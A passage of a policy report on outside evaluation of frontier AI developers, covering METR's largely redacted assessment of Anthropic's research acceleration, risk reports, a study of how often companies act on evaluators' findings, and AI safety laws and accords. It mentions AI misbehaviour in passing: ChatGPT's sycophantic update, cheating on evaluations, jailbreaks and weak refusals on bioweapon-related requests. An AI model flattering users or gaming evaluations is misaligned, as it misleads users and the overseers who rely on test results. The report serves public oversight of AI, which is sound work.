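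METR also saw figures on each main stage of training and the computing power it used, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its staff, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists staffing data and employee surveys, but notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

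Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, even without METR's agreement. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR could also freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

METR had recently worked on weaker terms. When it reviewed another part of the August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR wrote that review from Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic redacted nothing. Earlier in the year, METR had also run a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except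 in places METR had marked.

The assessment with the best access also had the most evidence it could not publish. A study of how fast a company improves its models has to examine the information its competitors would most like to have, whereas a reviewer who reads only a finished report sees little confidential information.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

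The public part of the case uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The result depends heavily on how the analyst sets up the comparison. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that its models already score close to the maximum and have little room to improve.

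Internal models affect the estimate too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9. Readers of the cards therefore already had a sign of the acceleration, but one based on fewer models.

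METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, but researchers at Anthropic told METR of "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

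AP's one-sentence summary (2026) omitted some of these qualifications, reporting that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, which are easier to score than most real work, and METR considers the link to broader ability uncertain.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss included key intermediate measures, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and estimates of algorithmic progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power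 by using better methods).

The table below compares what METR published on four questions with what readers lack.

| Question | What METR published | What readers lack |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | About twice the earlier rate, with the AECI analysis and its range | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
| How much of this is due to AI? | A guess of about 80% overall | Figures for each stage of training |
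| Could something slow it down? | No obvious bottleneck over the next year | Details of the bottlenecks METR considered |
| What will the next models be like? | No forecasts for future models | Details of Anthropic's forecasts |

METR wrote that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### What a reader can still infer

The AECI estimate is the part outsiders can assess best, because METR published its interval and showed how the estimate changes under other assumptions. It is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's scores have been rising faster since October 2025, but weaker evidence that the rate doubled, since one analysis found an increase of only 1.1 times.

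Readers can also infer a little about the unpublished evidence from METR's overall judgement. METR's central figure of 2 is close to the 1.9 from the benchmarks, and the range it would find unsurprising, from 1.3 to 3, is slightly wider than the benchmark interval. The unpublished evidence evidently did not lead METR to a very different figure or make it much more certain, though it may have contained strong signs in both directions that roughly cancelled out.

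Mowshowitz draws a bolder conclusion, that METR was implying it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. METR's own description gives this limited support. It wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure what to make of it. But Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If the private data changed their minds, they probably saw something persuasive in it, though nobody else can check whether it should have persuaded them.

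The claim about bottlenecks is the hardest to assess, because readers have METR's conclusion but almost none of the analysis behind it. The claim matters because an acceleration that will soon run into a shortage of computing power or good data is much less worrying than one that can continue.

Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a check METR had planned of how the company divided its computing power between improving its models' capabilities and making them safe. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A right to disclose redactions protects the public only partly, because a company that can drop a question does not need to redact the answer. In this case, readers know about the missing check because METR reported it.

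### What a risk report can cover

METR's second document concerns Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July. Unlike a system card, a risk report can describe what has happened since a model's release, including how the company itself uses the model. In August, for example, Anthropic wrote that Claude now produced a "large majority" of the code its staff merged into production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

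Anthropic also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An unreleased model may never have a model card, but it can still matter because staff may use it for research and an attacker might steal it.

The same article describes a failure that no card could have included on release day. In May 2025 Anthropic began releasing models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors, a total of about 133 million conversations. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog. The Claude Opus 4 card said that the model had stricter safeguards, which was true of the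 public product, but its readers had no way to learn about the exception.

These disclosures persuaded the commentator Mowshowitz, who writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of periodic risk reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that the company did not silently leave out the worst of them.

Risk reports still go out of date. METR published its review of the August report almost four months after the 15 July cut-off, and its conclusions were about the models of that date. A risk report's evidence can also fail to support its conclusion, as METR thought was the case with the report Anthropic wrote in February.

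METR (2026) set out that criticism in May. It agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR based its agreement on evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field of research. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. Its more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI substantially speeding up research before it could fully automate it.

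### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Anthropic was addressing that possibility directly, but the public and private versions of its risk report differed in emphasis. METR had both. The table compares their wording, as Brinsa reports it, and includes a calculation by METR.

| Version | What it contains on the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
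| Private report | A central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from the private figures | One leading indicator implies 1.97 |

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to 2, since a speed-up of 1.2 would also be "not yet" a factor of 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these measurements.

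Competition is a weak reason for withholding Anthropic's doubts about a sentence. An estimate of algorithmic progress might help another developer decide where to spend its money, but it is hard to see how knowing about those doubts would help a competitor train a better model.

The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

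These conditions concern the pace of progress relative to earlier years. Anthropic's sentence in August, as Benzinga describes it, concerned the pace of research relative to what it would be without AI. The two ratios can differ because other improvements can also speed up research. Progress could then be twice the old rate even if AI alone had less than doubled it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgments are consistent, because an early warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before they become dangerous.

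Anthropic's own position had changed by then. In a filing that same week for its planned sale of shares, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable if one accepts the central estimates, but METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so its benchmark analysis cannot show whether the company is above or below 2. Because this number is so hard to measure, Anthropic has a lot of discretion about when to announce that it has reached the threshold.

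### The case for evaluators inside the company

On 15 October, shortly before METR finished its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported that six people from METR could use nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk assessment team. Anthropic also gave them company hardware and office space, and could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

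Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It had promised to use outside auditors or evaluators when it signed the White House Accord.

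METR's review is a good argument for this approach. An outsider testing Claude through the public interface could not have discovered that Anthropic's private estimate was just below 2, or that the company thought the true figure might be higher. More benchmarks would not have helped either, because the problem was how the company had described what it knew.

Access can also make an evaluator less independent. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR received no fee, but it can work on a company's premises only as long as the company allows it. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

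Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. One member of METR's team had discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague without the same conflict. The precaution was sensible, but the case shows how easily such conflicts can arise when evaluators spend months among possible future colleagues.

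METR's conduct partly eases the worry. It criticised Anthropic's wording, disclosed the dropped check and put the extent of the redactions at the top of its report. An evaluator mainly concerned with pleasing its host would probably have done none of these things. But readers cannot know whether METR softened or left out other criticisms.

### Evidence or a verdict

It is also unclear how much an outside verdict is worth when its supporting evidence stays private. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written six weeks before the assessment came out, that investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra writes that the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for anyone to certify a company as safe, and that companies' claims are usually too vague to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, outsiders will have to trust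 that an evaluator isn't lying, but they should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra expects three benefits from publishing the evidence. Companies could learn from one another's safety work, which they find hard to share privately for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from fast progress, could help set standards. The public could tell whether an evaluator is good or just friendly to the companies.

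Cotra offers METR's August 2026 investigation of the Hugging Face incident as an example. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of that standard. Readers have enough evidence to question the benchmark estimate, but they have to trust METR's judgement on most of the evidence it found persuasive.

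Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around some redactions that protect intellectual property. Her argument and Anthropic's reason for redacting both start from the fact that competitors read these reports. She wants companies to copy one another's safety practices, but Anthropic doesn't want them to copy its research methods. Redacting information about algorithmic progress is easier to defend than hiding a failed safeguard, for example, because spreading research methods could speed up the process METR was investigating.

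Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could see the full assessment and whatever else the company knows. A subpoena would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence, but it would not help other researchers unless Congress published what it received.

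### How much assurance this provides

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for judging how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves. The levels rise from audits of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive its auditors.

METR's work at Anthropic belongs towards the lower end of this scale. METR could compare internal data with what employees told it, which an outside tester cannot do. But the assessment lasted only eleven weeks and concentrated on one question, and Anthropic could drop part of the plan. METR also relied largely on data that Anthropic supplied. Nothing in the published findings suggests that Anthropic falsified any of it, but an audit at the highest level would not have to assume that the data was genuine. The employee-like access announced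 in October could support a higher level if it becomes permanent and evaluators can choose what to look at.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the conditions behind them change. METR's agreement that catastrophic risk was low applies to the models Anthropic had on 15 July. If the pace of progress has doubled, the four months between that date and METR's review brought about as much improvement as eight months used to. A finding that once would have been useful for a year might now need replacing after six months, or sooner if Anthropic begins using a much stronger model internally.

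## Whether companies respond to outside findings

Access like METR's at Anthropic helps evaluators find problems, but the company still decides what to do about them. In November 2026, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, traced what companies had done about outside findings since 2023. Stephen Casper and three co-authors identified 179 findings of significant risk. They found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed for 154 of them (86%).

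### From 1,120 findings to 179

Casper and colleagues started with 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

| Stage | Findings | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | – |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% |
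| Findings of significant risk | 179 | 85% |
| No documented response | 154 | 86% |

To count as adverse, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard that was credible under the developers' own public safety frameworks. These frameworks deal mostly with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A test for bias, of the kind that Reuel and colleagues surveyed, would therefore seldom qualify, and ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 probably wouldn't either. The 909 findings that dropped out at this stage were therefore not necessarily favorable.

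Using the companies' own frameworks makes it harder for them to object that critics invented the hazard. It also makes the count depend on documents that the companies can rewrite. *Silent Revision* (2026) is an attempt to measure how much developers change their frameworks without disclosing the changes.

The next filter removed 32 findings that did not meet criteria for significant risk. The researchers had set those criteria in advance, which limited their freedom to choose ones that gave the most striking result.

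Casper and colleagues classified the findings themselves, and deciding whether a hazard is credible or a response proportionate takes judgement. Casper also has a known position on the subject. He helped write two papers, both published in January 2026, that favour closer outside scrutiny: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) and *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

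Individual misjudgements are unlikely to explain the result, though, because 65 of the 154 classifications would have to be wrong for the share without a response to fall below half. The result depends much more on how a response is defined.

### What counts as a response

Casper and colleagues counted a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, only if the company itself publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to outside findings.

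Suppose an outside evaluator finds a prompt that gets a model to help with hacking. The invented responses below show how strict the definition is.

| What happens next | Does it count? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The company writes, "We value outside research and keep improving." | No | It names no mitigation |
| The company blocks the prompt and publishes nothing | No | There is no public record |
| The company announces a new filter for exploit code | No | It does not link the filter to the finding |
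| The evaluator reports that the company fixed the fault | No | The company did not document the fix |
| The company explains why it thinks the test was invalid | No | A rebuttal is not a mitigation |
| The company announces a new filter and credits the evaluator's finding | Yes, if the filter is proportionate to the risk | It meets every condition |

In work that came after the study's cut-off, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. According to SecureBio's report, OpenAI then supplied a stricter variant. Under the definition, this change would count only if OpenAI also described it and connected it with SecureBio, so the result could depend on one sentence in the system card.

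It is harder to judge whether DeepSeek responded to an outside finding. CAISI found R1-0528 easy to jailbreak, and a year later a Chinese safety group found better safeguards in DeepSeek's latest model than in its earlier ones. DeepSeek may have acted on CAISI's finding, or it may have been improving its safeguards anyway. The improvement would count as a response only if DeepSeek attributed it to the finding.

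That rule is reasonable for studying whether outside evaluations influence companies, because it doesn't credit evaluators with improvements they may not have caused, but it is a poor way to find out whether models became safer.

The definition also excludes some useful reactions. Anthropic's August risk report addressed a possibility that METR had criticised the previous report for overlooking. Even if METR's criticism prompted this change, the change doesn't count because better reporting is not a mitigation.

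### What the missing records can show

Casper and colleagues found documented responses to 25 of 179 findings, or 14%. This share equals *r* × *d*, where *r* is the share of significant findings that companies respond to adequately and *d* is the share of those responses that they publicly document and attribute. Many combinations of *r* and *d* would produce 14%.

| Share of responses that companies document and attribute | Share of findings they must have responded to |
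|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 25% | 56% |
| 14% | 100% |

The study therefore establishes a minimum for how often companies respond, but not the true rate. It would find the same low rate whether companies fixed very little and always mentioned it or fixed everything and rarely mentioned it.

Companies have reasons to fix a fault without announcing it. A detailed account could help attackers find similar weaknesses or give lawyers evidence for a lawsuit. Engineers may also address dozens of reports in one update without recording which report led to which change.

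Some findings may not call for a new fix. If an evaluator finds that a model is better than experts at virology, the developer may already have released it with strict safeguards for that reason. The risk could then be under control even though the company has no mitigation to attribute to the evaluator.

The sample may also be unrepresentative, because it contains only what evaluators published. An evaluator who reports a fault privately and sees it fixed may never write about it, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. Companies can also restrict what evaluators publish. The Future of Life Institute (2025) recorded that one developer's terms let evaluators publish independently only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted their work. If such reviews removed serious findings that the company had not dealt with, the study would make companies look more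 responsive than they are.

A documented response may not have worked. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not properly test OpenAI's fix to GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. A company can meet the study's definition without anyone confirming that the hazard is gone.

Casper and colleagues conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers consistently respond in ways others can attribute and verify. Their figures support that conclusion, but not the stronger claim that companies ignore 86% of serious findings. The public has no good way to check how many findings companies ignore.

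### Findings before and after release

The 86% figure covers all significant findings, whatever stage the model had reached, but a company's options depend heavily on that stage.

Before release, a developer can still retrain the model, add a filter or delay the launch, and can usually explain the change in the model card it is about to publish. But until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Charnock and colleagues also point out that evaluators often have little time and limited information. If evaluators find a serious problem so close to release, the company must choose between a quick fix and a delayed launch.

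Companies can change a hosted model quickly after release, as OpenAI did when it rewrote ChatGPT's system prompt within days of the sycophantic update, but they have no scheduled document for reporting these changes. Developers of open-weight models cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, so a fix reaches only those who switch to a newer version.

Documented responses are therefore probably more common for findings made before release. The difference could be large, and the overall rate would not show it. As a hypothetical example, if 60 of the study's 179 findings came before release and 18 of those had a documented response, the rate for that group would be 30%. The other 119 findings would have the remaining 7 of the study's 25 documented responses, a rate of 6%.

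Companies have also had less time to respond to recent findings, so some of the 154 may still get a response. The study was published more than three years after a finding from early 2023, but less than four months after one from August 2026.

### Where a response could appear

The definition does not require a company to respond in any particular document, so a response could appear in at least four places. The study's totals do not show which place companies use most. Recent practice suggests that each place has a different weakness.

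| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Revised card | Anyone who looks up the model can find it | Developers mostly revise cards to correct their own errors or add products |
| Addendum | It has a date and room for new tests | Developers tend to publish one for a new model or a large update |
| Successor's card | The developer is writing one anyway | Users of the older model may never look there |
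| Separate post | The developer can publish it at once | Readers of the card may not know it exists |

A revised card is the best of these for someone deciding whether to use a particular model. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card often, which shows that frequent revision is feasible, but those revisions did not add outside findings.

A card can also report an outside finding without reporting what the developer did about it. In a July survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI replied that it included outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Under that policy, a reader could learn that an evaluator broke a safeguard but would still need to know whether and when the developer repaired it, and who checked the repair.

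### Reactions from companies and governments

No company or evaluator appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December. OpenAI had earlier said it wants outside testing to help validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots, and increase transparency. It also invites outsiders to review its methods and has specialists try its models on real tasks in their fields. A company could do all of this without publishing a reply to a particular finding.

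Companies may also have good reasons to reject a finding. OpenAI has advised evaluators to describe the system they tested and to check for problems such as cheating. A test that skips these steps may not reveal much about the public product. A published rebuttal would at least let readers compare the two arguments, although the study would not count the rebuttal as a response.

Governments seldom took binding action. Casper and colleagues documented policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), but only one of those cases involved a binding measure. A finding can still have political influence without a binding measure, as CAISI's 2025 results on DeepSeek did in Congress.

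The 19% for policy is not directly comparable with the 14% for companies, because the 19% is a share of all 211 adverse findings and policymakers can take up a finding without fixing anything.

### Duties to respond in other industries

Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. Casper and colleagues compare the accountability structures of AI evaluators with those of established oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Examples from the United States show that a finding in these industries can oblige someone to respond.

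| Industry | What sets the process off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Food | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a warning letter after an inspection | It asks the company to explain its corrections, normally within 15 working days, and can order a recall of dangerous food |
| Drugs | The FDA notifies a manufacturer that new safety information belongs on a label | The manufacturer has 30 days to propose a change or explain why none is needed |
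| Energy | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues a notice of violation | The operator normally explains in writing what it has corrected and when it will fully comply |
| Transport | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a recommendation to the Department of Transportation | The department has 90 days to state whether it will adopt all, part or none of it |
| Finance | The audit regulator criticises an accounting firm's quality controls | The regulator publishes the criticism if the firm does not deal with it within 12 months |

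The NTSB most resembles an AI evaluator such as METR, because it investigates and recommends but cannot order a repair. The Department of Transportation must still respond to its recommendations. The rule on drug labels requires companies to respond without requiring them to agree. Under the rule for accounting firms, a fault becomes public only if the firm fails to correct it, an approach that might suit AI safeguards whose weaknesses are dangerous to describe.

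*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) calls the monitoring of approved drugs the closest parallel to tracking AI's harm to people's development. Such monitoring tracks long-term side effects in varied populations, which trials before approval can miss. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly from clinical trials and aviation that mandatory disclosure, independent audits and incident reporting keep information reliable where private incentives would not.

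These comparisons are limited because AI evaluators have few agreed standards, whereas a nuclear inspector can check a plant against its licence. AI evaluation results can also change greatly with the harness or with how evaluators treat cheating, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol. A duty to respond would need a rule for which findings are sound and serious enough to trigger it.

The 179 significant findings came from 42 months of reports, an average of about four a month across all the developers. Even if the rate has risen since, large companies could probably manage to answer them.

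### Proposed remedies

Casper and colleagues recommend formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. The last three matter because a company may reply promptly but only promise a fix. Somebody still has to fix the fault, somebody else has to check the fix, and the evaluator has to test whether it still works in the next version.

Most proposals from evaluators in autumn 2026 focused on access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a company's systems, staff and documents. It dates the first such assessment, by METR, to March 2026. Evaluators with this access could check whether a company had made a fix it preferred not to describe publicly. They could also examine faults in the company's procedures, which Apollo Research notes can matter as much as the model itself.

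A company that gives outside evaluators access does not have to act on their findings. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to let evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose the terms of their work. It also asks companies to encourage evaluators to report where their conclusions differ from those of company employees. This would put disagreements on the public record, making it easier to notice when a company does not respond.

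Researchers without a company contract need a separate way to report what they find. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, argues that policy discussions focus on company staff and contractors and overlook independent researchers, who can react quickly when a new problem appears. These researchers are also the least likely to hear from the company what happened to their reports.

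The NTSB publishes the status of each of its recommendations, including whether it finds the recipient's response acceptable. A similar register for AI could list the model, the evaluator, the date of the finding and the status of the repair, without explaining how to exploit the fault.

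## What laws and agreements require developers to publish

Of the main laws on advanced AI models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety documents, while the European Union's AI Act has them report mostly to a regulator. None of these laws gives the public a register like the one kept by the US National Transportation Safety Board. In autumn 2026, companies also signed two voluntary agreements, the White House Accord and the Paris Call, in which they promised more outside auditing and testing.

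### Three laws compared

The table shows what each law requires of the largest developers. The European column combines the AI Act with the safety and security chapter of its Code of Practice, which explains how a company can comply.

| | SB 53 (California) | AI Act and Code (EU) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | Duties began in August 2025. Enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and begins in August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2027 |
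| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | As in California |
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Much as in California |
| What only the authority gets | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The full model report and incident reports | Incident reports and company filings |
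| Outside evaluation | Optional, but the developer must disclose its extent | Required, with two exemptions | Optional |
| Monitoring after release | No general duty | Required | No general duty |
| Updates | Framework reviewed yearly; new report for a substantially modified model | When new evidence undermines the model report, and every six months for top models, with exceptions | Much as in California |
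| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted "to create more transparency" but that safety would still depend partly on developers taking due care. The law requires any developer of a frontier model to publish basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part.

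SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law therefore does not cover matters such as bias, energy use and flattery.

Developers can put the required information in a system card, as long as they publish it by the day they release the model. Those parts of the card then serve as a legal disclosure. A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a penalty, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

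European regulators receive more information from developers than American regulators do, although the public may learn less in Europe than in the US. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer should send to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. According to the law firm BCLP, the Office gets a detailed model report before the model goes on the market. The published summary can leave out commercially sensitive information.

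Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The European Commission notes that this chapter is relevant to only a small number of companies, those with the most advanced models.

Of the three, only the European rules call for outside evaluation, and they allow two exemptions. According to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. The first exemption could cover many releases, since companies often make modest changes to a model they have already assessed.

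The Code also calls for developers to keep studying a model after release, for example by collecting users' reports, paying people who find faults and working with academic researchers. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they would identify and respond to a critical incident, but it does not require them to look for new evidence about models already in use.

For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, a penalty of 3% is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

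The first version of New York's law was tougher than the final one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties, which had been $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

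Of the two laws, New York's gives developers less time to report an incident. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The requirements could therefore become more detailed without another vote. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

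### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The document is two pages long and describes four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

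- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they identify.

The Accord had no dates at first. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the White House announced in early December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, announce a roadmap for its technical controls and hire an outside auditor, though there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for the technical controls, and it will aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

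The roadmap is the only item on this list that companies have promised to announce. Auditors report to the board committee, and the reported terms don't require anyone to publish the findings. A company could meet the December deadline with an arrangement as open as METR's work inside Anthropic, or by hiring a firm whose conclusions stay inside the company.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the question is fair. If an AI company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the auditor doesn't have to meet any outside standard, the auditor has little reason to challenge the company.

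The federal government also reviews some models itself under a voluntary framework that supports an executive order of 2 June. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the president to make that framework public. Unless it is published, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass.

### The Paris Call

Signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, promise the public more. They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a shared public repository for material such as test results and risk assessments, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). If they did this thoroughly, readers could compare results across companies much more easily than with system cards. Developers also commit to disclosing their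 models' capabilities, limits and known risks.

The commitment to support outside testing is much weaker. Developers promise to do so "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. The text has no deadlines or penalties.

The list of signatories has been changing. On the first day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and said the statement was still being updated. The Dutch version of 10 November lists nine governments, now including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, because it omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the urgent priorities.

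Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked effective enforcement.

### Independent verifiers in California

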